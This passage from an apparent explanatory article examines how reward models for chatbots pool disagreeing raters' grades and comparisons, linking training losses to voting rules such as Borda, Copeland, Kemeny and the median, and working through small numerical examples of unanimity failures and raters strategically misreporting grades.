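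The simulated raters also shared the same underlying opinions, except for some malicious raters in a separate test. Real raters who disagree about frankness would give Mehestan conflicting evidence about each other's scales, just as raters 1 and 4 would distort a Rasch model's estimates.

### Does anything survive if the scales are arbitrary?

A developer who distrusts rating scales altogether can discard the numbers and keep only each rater's ranking of the answers. Wang and Shah proved that, contrary to what many researchers have thought, this can lose useful information even when raters' scales can be distorted in any way.

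In the simplest case, two raters each grade one of two answers, assigned at random. Each rater may distort the scale in any way, as long as they would always give a better answer a higher grade. Neither rater has ranked the answers, so a developer who uses only rankings has to guess which is better and will be right half the time.

Wang and Shah's rule usually picks the answer with the higher grade, and does so more often when the gap is large:

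chance of picking the higher-graded answer = ½ × (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap))

Other functions of the gap also work, as long as they start at 0 or above, keep rising and stay below 1.

Suppose answer X deserves a 2 and answer Y deserves a 1. One rater is accurate and the other adds two points to everything.

| Who grades X | Grade for X | Grade for Y | Chance that the rule picks X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
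| The lenient rater | 4 | 1 | 87.5 percent |
| The accurate rater | 2 | 3 | 25 percent |

Each row is equally likely, so the rule picks the better answer 56.25 percent of the time. It does better than guessing because the gap between the grades is 3 when the better answer has the higher grade and only 1 when the worse answer does.

This is true whatever the raters' scales are. Adding X's lead over Y in the two rows gives 3 − 1 = 2. This must equal the sum of the leads that each rater would have given X if they had graded both answers, 1 + 1. Both of those leads are positive because both raters would grade X higher, so if X is behind in one row, it must be ahead by more in the other.

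The rule has to be partly random. A developer who always picked the answer with the higher grade would be right in the first row and wrong in the second, which is no better than guessing. Any other fixed rule must sometimes pick the answer with the lower grade. If two perfectly accurate raters gave the grades that lead to this choice, the rule would be wrong at least half the time. The result is compatible with Sen's theorem, which covers fixed rules that ignore any shift or stretch of a rater's grades.

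Wang and Shah extended the result to two other cases. In the first, many raters each grade one of two answers. The average and the median can then do no better than guessing, however many raters there are. For example, one very lenient rater can decide which average is higher. Splitting the raters into pairs, applying the random rule to each pair and taking a majority vote always beats guessing. In the second case, raters each grade two answers from a longer list, and every true order is equally likely. A rule that uses the grades then finds the full order more often than any rule that uses only rankings. It starts with an order that fits all the raters' rankings, then uses the grades to order adjacent answers when the rankings don't settle which is better.

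The proof guarantees only that the rule beats guessing, possibly by very little. Suppose the lenient rater would give X a 4 and Y a 3.9, and a very harsh rater would give them 0.1 and 0. The rule would then be right only 50.2 percent of the time. The rule also makes avoidable errors when the raters' grades are already comparable. In a simulation with two accurate raters, it made about 25 percent fewer errors than guessing, whereas picking the higher grade would have made none. Wang and Shah had careful reviewers in mind, and they acknowledge that people who rush through small online tasks may give grades that don't match their own rankings.

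So grades on unknown scales can contain more than rankings, but a developer may still have good practical reasons to collect rankings. Zhao and colleagues combined the two by using comparisons to put the paintings in order and fixing the scale with a few paintings that the specialists had graded almost identically. Two statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores then differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without the fixed paintings.

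### Asking for amounts of money

Whitfill and Slocum tried to avoid the problem by asking raters how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. Each amount describes a difference between two answers, so a rater's general harshness doesn't affect it.

Their proof that comparisons can't always find the best model uses two models that behave identically except on two questions. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a spelling question. A developer who cares more about medicine prefers the first model, and one who cares more about spelling prefers the second. Both developers agree on which answer to each question is better, so their comparisons are identical. Any training method would therefore choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model. More data wouldn't help,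 because their comparisons would still be identical.

Whitfill and Slocum also proved that having raters name amounts of money solves this problem, if the data cover every question and answer and each extra dollar is worth the same. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores matches the amount the rater named.

The method also did well in three training experiments. In each, Whitfill and Slocum tested it against direct preference optimization, a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

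- *Choosing between two models.* The models differed on only three questions, so raters could also judge which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods chose differently, the figures were 92 and 33 percent.
- *Training on simulated preferences.* An existing reward model supplied exact differences in quality in place of people. The language model trained on these differences earned an average reward 50 percent higher than the one trained only on which answer was better.
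- *Training on the raters' own amounts.* On new pairs of answers, the two methods favoured the better answer about equally often, 51.6 percent of the time for amounts and 51.1 percent for comparisons. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the amount at stake, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. Comparisons did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, by 66.7 percent to 55.6.

The first experiment is the most convincing, because the raters' overall choice was separate from the amounts they had named. The second shows what exact measurements could achieve, but people don't give them. The third fits the theory that amounts direct training towards important differences, although both methods were close to chance when every pair counted equally.

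### Whose money?

A dollar means less to a rich rater than to a poor one. If a rich rater would pay $20 for an improvement and a poor rater would pay $2 for it, adding the amounts gives the rich rater ten times as much influence.

Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between raters by dividing each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This is a form of separate rescaling and has some of the weaknesses that Allouah and colleagues identified. If one rater judged mostly dangerous medical advice and another judged mostly punctuation, dividing would give both sets of amounts the same spread, so a punctuation error could count as much as dangerous advice. This probably did little harm in their data, because only five raters produced it and each judged thousands of pairs. The problem would matter more with a thousand raters who each judged a few dozen pairs, or with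 specialists who judged only their own subject.

The amounts may also be unreliable measures. The raters didn't have to pay them, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found little difference between real and hypothetical payments. Some judgments were given as multiples of a reference improvement rather than in money. Raters agreed about 67 percent of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged, even though they could earn bonuses for agreeing.

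Dividing by the spread is easier to defend for Whitfill and Slocum's purpose than for pooling a group's views. They want to satisfy only the developer's preference, so a rater's wealth is a source of error, as is any tendency to care more than the developer does. If the raters' own preferences count, the developer has to decide whether raters who care more should have more influence, and can't tell from the amounts whether a rater cares more or has more money.

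Suppose raters 1 to 3 in the novelist example would each pay $1 to get the frank answer instead of the cautious one, and raters 4 and 5 would each pay $3 for the reverse. Adding up the amounts favours the cautious answer by $6 to $3. If raters 4 and 5 named amounts three times as large as everyone else's on the other questions too, dividing each rater's amounts by their spread would make all five raters count equally, and the frank answer would win by three to two. If their amounts on the other questions were more like everyone else's, the cautious answer could still win. So the result after dividing depends on what raters 4 and 5 would pay for answers that have nothing to do with novels.

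## What rule does a reward model apply to the grades it is trained on?

Developers may choose a pooling rule without realizing it when they choose a reward model's *loss*, the measure of error that training minimizes. When raters disagree about an answer, no single score matches all their grades, and the loss determines which score is the best compromise. If the model can give each answer any score, the common losses reproduce known voting rules. Real reward models are more constrained because they score every answer with one function, and as a result they can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

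### Losses for grades

Suppose raters give an answer the grades g₁ to gₙ and the model gives it the score s. The squared error is

(s − g₁)² + (s − g₂)² + … + (s − gₙ)²

The slope of this total with respect to s is twice the sum of the differences s − g₁, s − g₂ and so on. The slope is zero when n × s equals the sum of the grades, so the best score is the average. Training on squared error, as Wang and colleagues did with the NVIDIA grades, is therefore score voting. Trained on all five raters' grades, the model would learn 2.4 for the frank answer A and 3 for the cautious answer B.

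The absolute error adds up the distances between s and each grade. Raising s slightly brings it closer to every grade above it and further from every grade below it, by the same amount. This lowers the total as long as more grades lie above s than below, so the best score is the median, and A now beats B by 4 to 3. When the number of grades is even, any score between the two middle grades does equally well, whereas majority judgment takes the lower one. The loss also lacks majority judgment's tie-breaking rule, so answers with the same median get the same score.

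A developer can move the model's score to a different position in the ordered list of grades by penalizing errors unevenly. If the penalty per point is four times as large for scoring too high as for scoring too low, the score with the smallest total penalty has about a fifth of the grades below it. A's score would then be 0.

### Losses for comparisons

Most developers train on comparisons, and the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If r is the reward, the model gives the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z as

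σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−t))

When two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 gets a 73 percent chance. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the chance the model gave to the rater's choice. A choice given a 90 percent chance adds 0.11 to the total loss, and one given a 10 percent chance adds 2.3.

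Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that minimizing this loss ranks answers by their Borda scores. Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any reward. As r(y) changes, the slope of the loss is proportional to the sum, over all the other answers z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − share of raters who prefer y to z

At the minimum this sum is zero, so the shares for y have the same total as the model's predictions for y. The total of the shares is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of other answers. We can add ½ to both totals, as if y were also compared with itself. The total of the predictions is then the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it always increases with r(y). An answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

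In the novelist example, raters 1 to 3 rank the answers A, B, C, and raters 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the answers' rewards that minimize the loss, with C's reward set to 0.

| | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda total | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (frank) | | 3/5 | 3/5 | 6/5 | 1.24 |
| B (cautious) | 2/5 | | 1 | 7/5 | 1.55 |
| C (vague) | 2/5 | 0 | | 2/5 | 0 |

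The model ranks B first and predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer A to B, although 60 percent do. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have led by 0.41 in reward. Adding C reverses the order of A and B even though no rater has changed their mind about them, so independence fails. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of votes, with colours instead of answers, to argue that standard RLHF can override a clear majority.

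The reversal may be reasonable, since B also has the higher average grade. The comparisons with C hint at this, because raters 4 and 5 think even the vague answer is better than A. But the hint depends on which answers the developer happened to include. Suppose the chatbot had also written three paraphrases of B, and raters were evenly split between the four versions. A's total would be 3.0 and each version of B would have 2.9, so A would win. Adding paraphrases of C instead would increase B's lead.

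Chatbots often produce many versions of one answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer being compared, so that near-copies share their influence. The developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

### Taking the majority first

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winners. The same proof then applies, but every share becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's total is the number of answers it beats. Ranking answers by this total is called the *Copeland rule*. A beats B and C, B beats only C, and C beats neither, so the order is A, B, C. The 3 to 2 vote for A over B now counts as much as the 5 to 0 vote for B over C.

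The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, but here it doesn't. The majority labels fit the order A, B, C perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the rewards grow. Adding a small penalty on large rewards gives the loss a finite minimum without changing the order.

The Copeland rule violates independence too. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer has one win, so all three tie. Without C, A would beat B.

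### Raters with strong feelings

A comparison doesn't record how much a rater cares, but raters who care more may choose more consistently. Aouad and colleagues show that the standard loss responds to this consistency in an odd way. They assume that each rater has a personal reward function and chooses with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives. If rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features, and the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of

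p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rater picks one answer rather than the other. For a pair where the rater is split 60 to 40 this is 0.24, and for a pair where the rater is 99 percent sure it is about 0.01. Raters who are usually sure of their choice therefore get less weight. This helps to explain Aouad and colleagues' earlier example, in which a minority's large losses hardly affected the result.

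Their alternative, the *sign estimator*, changes only the loss. The new loss counts the recorded choices that go against the reward's order and ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. When utilities are spread symmetrically, the majority and the average agree on every pair, so the order that contradicts the fewest choices is also the order of average utility. Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated people modelled on real users, without making the simulated preferences symmetric. The standard loss produced an order that differed from the population's average preference on 12 percent of pairs, compared with 8 percent for the sign estimator.

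When raters have compared every pair and the model can give any score, minimizing this count is also a known voting rule, the *Kemeny rule*. With the five raters, the order A, B, C matches 11 of their 15 choices and B, A, C matches 10, so A wins. B would win by average grade. The raters' preferences for A over B are 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3 points, which is far from symmetric, but a loss that depends only on the direction of each choice does not reflect this.

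### Comparing answers to different questions

Comparisons also don't measure how good the answers to one question are relative to the answers to another. If a developer added 10 to the reward of every answer to one question, the Bradley-Terry loss would stay the same, because it depends only on the differences between the rewards of answers to the same question.

Squared error on grades does fit this overall level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the average squared error for one question into two parts. One depends on how the errors differ between the answers, and the other is

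(average reward for the question − average grade for the question)²

They trained otherwise identical models with and without the part about averages, then used each model to pick the best 30 percent of answers from a pool covering many questions. With the larger of two base models, including that part raised the average grade of the chosen answers by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But the model trained without it ranked answers to the same question slightly better, ordering 76.1 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3 percent.

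The overall level of rewards for a question cancels out when a chatbot chooses among answers to that question. But it matters when a developer uses rewards to select training examples from many questions, because comparisons between answers to the same question can't show whether the best answer to a hard question is better than the worst answer to an easy one.

### Keeping the three grades that agree most

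The developer may also pool the grades before training. For example, Wang and colleagues added two raters if the first three grades for an answer differed by more than 2 points, then kept only the three closest grades. If even those three differed by more than 2 points, they dropped the question and both its answers. Together with other quality checks, this filtering removed about half of all the grades.

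Statisticians call the average of the most tightly packed half of a sample the *shorth*. With five grades, that half is the closest three, so minimizing squared error on the kept grades gives the shorth of all five. Like the median, the shorth turns A's grades of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 into a 4, but raising a grade can lower the shorth, which never happens with the median.

| First three grades | Next two | Grades kept | Average |
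| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 2 | none needed | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

In the top two rows, one rater raises a grade from 2 to 4 and the answer's score falls from 1.67 to 0.33. The higher grade creates enough disagreement to bring in two more raters, who dislike the answer, and the procedure then discards the 4. The score can also fall without new information from extra raters. In the bottom two rows, five raters grade the answer both times, and the last rater raises a 1 to a 4. The score falls because the raised grade leaves the cluster and a 0 takes its place.

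Unanimity can fail too if the extra raters grade only the disputed answer. Suppose three raters give answer X grades of 1, 4 and 4 and answer Y grades of 0, 2 and 2. X's grades differ by 3 points, so it goes to two more raters, who both give it a 1. The procedure keeps the three 1s and scores X at 1. Y's grades differ by only 2 points, so Y keeps its average of 1.33 and scores higher than X. Yet all three raters who saw both answers preferred X, and the other two would have as well if they had given Y a 0.

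Filtering may still be worthwhile when most disagreement comes from carelessness or confusion. Wang and colleagues' reward model scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. The same base model scored 73.9 percent when they trained it on Anthropic's much larger HH-RLHF data set. But the two data sets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. RewardBench also has only one correct choice for each pair, so it can't show whether filtering removed a legitimate minority view.

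### The same filter for comparisons

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) applied the filter to comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without the option of 0. The team averaged the three closest scores and rounded to a whole number. They would discard a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, because the three closest scores (−1, 2 and 3) span 4 points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses the same procedure.

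Both data sets exclude pairs whose average score rounds to 0 from reward-model training. Combined with the 2-point limit, this ensures that the kept scores for each remaining pair all favour the same answer. Three kept scores that favour different answers can lie within 2 points of each other only if they are all 1s and −1s, as in −1, −1 and 1, and their average then rounds to 0. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 22 percent of the pairs had a rounded average of 0, and the 2-point limit had already removed about 10 percent.

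If raters 1 to 3 score A as slightly better than B, and raters 4 and 5 score B as much better, the filter keeps the three mild preferences and the model learns that A is slightly better. The loss can't account for the two strong preferences for B because the filter removed them from the data.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also tested a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". If a developer applied this loss to each of the five raters' comparisons separately, the two who found B much better would outweigh the three who found A slightly better by 6 to 3, whereas A would win by 3 to 2 under the ordinary loss. The paper applied it to the filtered averages instead, where it raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 percent.

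### Panels of AI raters

AI raters' verdicts also need pooling. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, used a panel of three AI models to evaluate how chatbots describe political parties' positions. They tested finished chatbots, but a developer could use the same steps to produce a training score. The AI raters answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it added claims that the evidence didn't support. The majority decided each question, and the score for each of three qualities was the share of its questions that the reply passed. Peters and colleagues then averaged the three scores for each kind of evidence the chatbot had received, such as clear or contradictory evidence. They combined these averages with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, so one poor result lowers the final score more than it would in an ordinary average.

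The order of these steps can change the score. Suppose three AI raters grade a reply on three questions, and each fails it on a different question and passes it on the other two. Every question then has two passes out of three, so the majority verdicts give the reply 100 percent. Averaging the raters' own scores would give it 67 percent.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead had one model grade the same answer ten times and averaged the grades. Averaging reduces random variation in that model's grades, but not any bias that all ten share.

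### When one function scores every answer

So far we have assumed that the model can give each answer any score. In practice it computes scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others.

Suppose every rater gives answer X a 0, answer Y a 4 and answer Z a 3. Each answer has a single feature, such as its length, with values of 0 for X, 1 for Y and 2 for Z. If the reward has to be a straight line, the least-squares fit is

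reward = 0.83 + 1.5 × feature

X gets 0.83, Y gets 2.33 and Z gets 3.83. Z scores higher than Y, although every rater gave Y the higher grade, because a straight line can't rise from X to Y and then fall from Y to Z. The raters agreed completely, so neither averaging the grades nor taking their median could have caused this.

A reward model can violate unanimity even when it is able to express each rater's opinions, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The paper studies *linear* rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and assumes that every rater's own ranking comes from such a reward. Any one rater's reward would therefore respect every unanimous preference. The paper proves that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss on comparisons, can still produce a reward that violates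 one.

Their example has six answers in three pairs of near-copies: P and P′, Q and Q′, and R and R′. A majority ranks them P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R, and the rest rank them R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. Everyone prefers R′ to R, but the fitted reward ranks R above R′. Of the 15 comparisons, 12 are between answers from different pairs, which have very different features, and the two groups disagree about all 12. The best compromise on these largely determines the weights. R and R′ have almost the same features, so getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss.

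Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this as the effect of a limited budget. In their one-rater case, the weights, treated as a vector, must have length 1. The table uses the kind of numbers their argument requires.

| Answer | Two features | Rater's own reward (weights 0.5 and 1) | Fitted reward (weights 0.998 and 0.055) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
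| P | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater ranks the answers P, R, Q, but the fitted reward ranks them P, Q, R. P is far from the other two answers along the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature raises the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice in two of the three comparisons. This lowers the loss by more than misranking Q and R raises it.

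Ge and colleagues' example has no such limit on the weights, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect. If some raters prefer P to Q and others prefer Q to P, a large gap between the two scores increases the training loss whichever answer scores higher. The model therefore can't increase all its weights until every unanimous preference has a clear margin.

### Do better models or better data help?

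Ge and colleagues first tried training only on the majority's choice for each pair. If those choices form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can express, the fitted reward produces that ranking, which the standard losses also fail to guarantee. But they proved that no linear rule based only on majority choices can guarantee unanimity.

They then designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward can put there while keeping every unanimous pair in order. The rule depends on each rater's ranking coming from a linear reward. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that keeps all the unanimous pairs in order, as with the straight line through X, Y and Z.

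Unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Their examples need more answers as the model becomes more flexible, though. With two features, their construction uses 8 answers for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. A large language model can also change its features during training, and Halpern and colleagues regard the linear case as a convenient simplification of how developers build reward models. The theorems therefore don't show that large reward models often get unanimous preferences wrong.

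Hollender and Kraiczy had more success changing the data. For linear rewards, and under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, so that no direction can use up the budget at the expense of another. The majority's ranking can still lose, and a developer whose answers come from a chatbot would find it hard to spread the differences so evenly.

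### How much slack restores the axioms?

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* takes the features and comparisons as given and adds a separate correction, or *slack*, to each answer's reward. It finds the smallest total slack that makes the answer preferred by all raters, or by a majority, lead by a chosen margin in each pair. If the majority preferences form cycles, it drops some of the majority pairs but keeps all the unanimous ones.

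In the straight-line example, X, Y and Z have feature values of 0, 1 and 2, so a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, X > Y > Z and Z > Y > X. The raters' ranking is Y > Z > X. If the required margin is 0.001, a weight of 0.0005 and a slack of 0.0015 for Y give X, Y and Z rewards of 0, 0.002 and 0.001, which match the raters' ranking.

For m answers, the smallest total slack is never more than

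margin × m² ÷ 4

and some cases need at least half the largest whole number of margins that this formula allows. With 2,000 answers, the limit is a million times the margin. The total can therefore be small if the margin is tiny, but then the reward barely distinguishes between answers about which every rater agrees.

Slack also helps only with answers in the data. A new answer has features but no correction, so the developer can use only the linear part to score it. The paper therefore proposes a second method, which also penalizes the linear part for each pair it doesn't separate by the full margin. The authors tested it on the rankings that groups of five people gave to sets of four AI-written statements about political questions. They fitted rewards to 500 questions at a time and measured how often the linear part ranked pairs in the opposite order from the data.

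| Pairs reversed | New method | Bradley-Terry loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous pairs | 0.44 percent | 2.24 percent |
| Majority pairs | 1.72 percent | 22.71 percent |
| All pairs | 1.39 percent | 17.51 percent |

The figure for majority pairs makes the Bradley-Terry loss look worse than it should, because ranking by Borda score can put a pair in the opposite order from the majority even when the model fits perfectly. The reversed unanimous pairs are better evidence of a problem, since the Borda count would never reverse them. The error rate on these pairs is low, at about one in 45, but the new method made only a fifth as many of these errors with the same kind of reward.

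### How training enlarges small differences

The size of the gap between two answers' rewards matters as well as their order, because training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward). With β at 5, averaging produces a 20-to-1 preference for B. An error of 0.6 in the reward model's gap could cancel that preference, or create one just as large where the raters had none.

Conversely, a reward that ranks answers correctly but with tiny gaps barely favors the better ones. The experiments on slack used a margin of 0.00001. If two answers' rewards differ by that much and β is 5, the better answer becomes only 0.005 percent more likely relative to the other, even if every rater preferred it.

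Training can also turn a tie into a preference. If a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, the answers have equal Borda scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that randomness in training would probably still give one answer a slightly higher reward. A reward 0.1 higher makes an answer 1.6 times as likely as each of the others when β is 5, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 20.

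They propose replacing the reward with a *maximal lottery*, which gives each answer a probability of being chosen. The probabilities are set so that, in a vote between an answer drawn from the lottery and one drawn from any other set of probabilities, the lottery would at least tie on average. With these three rankings, the lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. With the five raters in the novelist example, it always chooses A, because A beats each other answer by 3 votes to 2.

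With the Bradley-Terry loss, the result for those five raters depends heavily on which answers they compared. Suppose the answers start out equally likely and β is 5. If the raters compared only A and B, the trained chatbot gives the frank answer about 88 percent of the time. If they also compared both with C, it gives the cautious answer about 82 percent of the time. Adding the vague answer, C, causes this change even though the chatbot gives that answer less than once in 2,000 replies.

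## What can a rater gain by reporting a false grade?

Whether a rater can gain by reporting a false grade depends on what the rater wants and how the developer pools the grades. A rater may want an answer's pooled grade to be as close as possible to the grade they think it deserves. Such a rater can often gain by lying if the developer takes the average, but never if the developer takes the median. A rater who instead wants a favourite answer to beat the others, whatever grades they get, can sometimes gain under either rule.

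### Moving one answer's grade

Suppose three raters think an answer deserves a 2, a 3 and a 4. If they all report honestly, the average is 3. The first rater thinks that is too high and can lower it to 2.33 by reporting a 0. The second rater then thinks the average is too low and can report a 4 to raise it.

| | Honest grades | After the first false grade | After the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
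| First rater | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rater | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Third rater | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

The last column is an equilibrium, because no rater can bring the average closer to their own view by changing their grade again. In any such equilibrium, a rater who thinks the average is too low must already be reporting a 4, or they would raise their grade, and a rater who thinks it is too high must already be reporting a 0. Only a rater who is exactly satisfied with the average can report a grade in between. Most of the grades are therefore 0s and 4s, so the developer sees a wide split between three people whose honest views were close together.

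With the median, the honest result is also 3, but the first rater can't lower it by reporting 0, because grades of 0, 3 and 4 still have a median of 3. A rater whose true grade is below the median can only leave the median unchanged or raise it further from their own grade. The reverse holds for a rater whose true grade is above the median, and a rater whose true grade is the median already has the result they want. Balinski and Laraki call such a rule strategy-proof in grading. They prove that, among rules that meet their basic conditions, only the order functions have this property.

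### Adding fixed votes to the panel

The economist Hervé Moulin found a larger family of strategy-proof rules in 1980. The theorem applies Duncan Black's assumption to grades: each rater has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, restate the theorem for a panel of *n* raters. A rule treats all raters alike, never picks a grade when everyone prefers some other grade, and is strategy-proof if and only if it works like this:

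pooled grade = median of the *n* raters' grades and *n* − 1 fixed votes

The developer chooses the fixed votes in advance, four of them when there are five raters. Putting two at 0 and two at 4 gives the ordinary median of the raters' grades, and putting all four at 0 gives the lowest grade any rater reported.

Balinski and Laraki's theorem allows fewer rules because it also requires the pooled grade to rise whenever every rater raises their grade. *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions* (Jennings, 2010) drops that requirement and recommends the *linear median*, which spaces the fixed votes evenly. For five raters, the fixed votes are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. Grades of 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0 give a pooled grade of 2.4, which stays the same if every rater raises their grade by 1, to 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1.

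In the novelist example, the linear median is 2.4 for the frank answer A, 3 for the cautious answer B and 2 for the vague answer C, the same as their averages. It always equals the average when every grade is 0 or 4. It also equals the grade that averaging reaches once raters have finished exaggerating. For the three raters above, the fixed votes are 1.33 and 2.67, and the median of these and the honest grades is 2.67. A developer who likes averages but expects raters to exaggerate could therefore use the linear median to get the grade that averaging would end up with, but from honest reports.

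Nakada and Yoshimura give a reason unrelated to lying to prefer the ordinary median. They require that the chosen grade never lose a majority vote to another grade, whatever the raters think of grades other than their favourites. They also require that changes to the most extreme grades not affect which grade is chosen. With an odd number of raters, the median is the only rule that meets both conditions and never picks a grade when there is another that every rater prefers.

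Moulin's theorem depends on single-peaked preferences. Suppose three raters favour grades of 4, 2 and 0 for an answer, so the median is 2. If the first rater would rather see the answer strongly discouraged than given a middling grade, they can report 0 and lower the median to 0. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) examines how much a voter must know about the others to lie without risk in such cases.

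Raters could also vote on the standard for a good answer instead of on the answers themselves. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) studies rules for deciding whether people have enough to live on. Each rule lists minimum combinations, such as a certain income together with a certain level of health, and passes anyone who meets at least one of them. For chatbots, the equivalent might be "accuracy of at least 3 and clarity of at least 2". Each group member proposes a rule, and the group adopts the rule that passes whatever a majority of the proposals would pass. If three raters propose minimum accuracies of 1, 2 and 4, for example, the group adopts the median, 2. The paper proves that this method is strategy-proof if the group has an odd number of members and each prefers rules closer to their own.

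This protects the choice of standard but not how raters apply it. Basili and colleagues assume that anyone can verify a person's circumstances, but a rater has to judge how accurate an answer is and can lie about that judgment.

### Making a favourite win

Balinski and Laraki mention a judge in the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics who tried to manipulate the outcome for reasons unrelated to the skating. The median offers much less protection against a judge like that, who cares about who wins.

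The best-known result on this kind of lying is the *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings of three or more options. If every option can win and no single voter always decides the winner, a voter can sometimes get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard also proved a version for other kinds of ballot, including grades. Unless one voter decides the result or only two results are possible, some voter's best ballot will depend on how the others vote.

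Other results cover rules that produce a whole ranking, which is closer to what a reward model does. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that, with four or more options, no rule is strategy-proof if it returns the majority's order whenever the majority votes on each pair form a ranking.

With only two options, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because a false vote can't help the voter's favourite win. But raters can manipulate rules that use grades, even with two options. Suppose three raters grade answers X and Y.

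| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.00 |

Y wins by median grade, although rater 1 prefers X. If rater 1 gives Y a 0 instead of a 3, Y's median falls to 0 and X wins. By average grade, X wins if everyone is honest, but rater 2 prefers Y and can make Y win by giving X a 0. In a majority vote, X would win by 2 to 1, and none of the three raters could gain by lying.

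Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule meeting their basic conditions can prevent this kind of manipulation, but that order functions partly limit it. If a rater prefers X and Y is ahead, they may be able to lower Y's pooled grade or raise X's, but never both. A rater can lower Y's median only if they graded Y at or above it. They graded X higher than Y, and X's median is below Y's, so their grade for X is already above X's median and raising it does nothing. Under averaging, a rater can usually do both. But the limit doesn't help in the example, where lowering Y was enough.

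When there are only two answers, raters can safely exaggerate without knowing anything about the rest of the panel, because giving the favourite a 4 and the other a 0 can never hurt the favourite under either rule. With three answers, exaggerating can backfire. Rater 4 in the novelist example likes B best, then C, then A, and might give C a 0 to help B. If the real contest is between C and A, that 0 helps A, rater 4's least favourite. Raters who can't see each other's grades often won't know which answers are close, so they have some reason to be honest.

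### Averages and medians in the novelist example

If everyone is honest, B averages 3.0 and A averages 2.4. One of A's three supporters can bring B level with A by giving B a 0. If two of them do this, B's average falls to 1.8 and A wins. B also drops below C, which averages 2.0, although all five raters think B is better than C. A developer who trains a reward model on the whole ranking would therefore get a second error that nobody intended.

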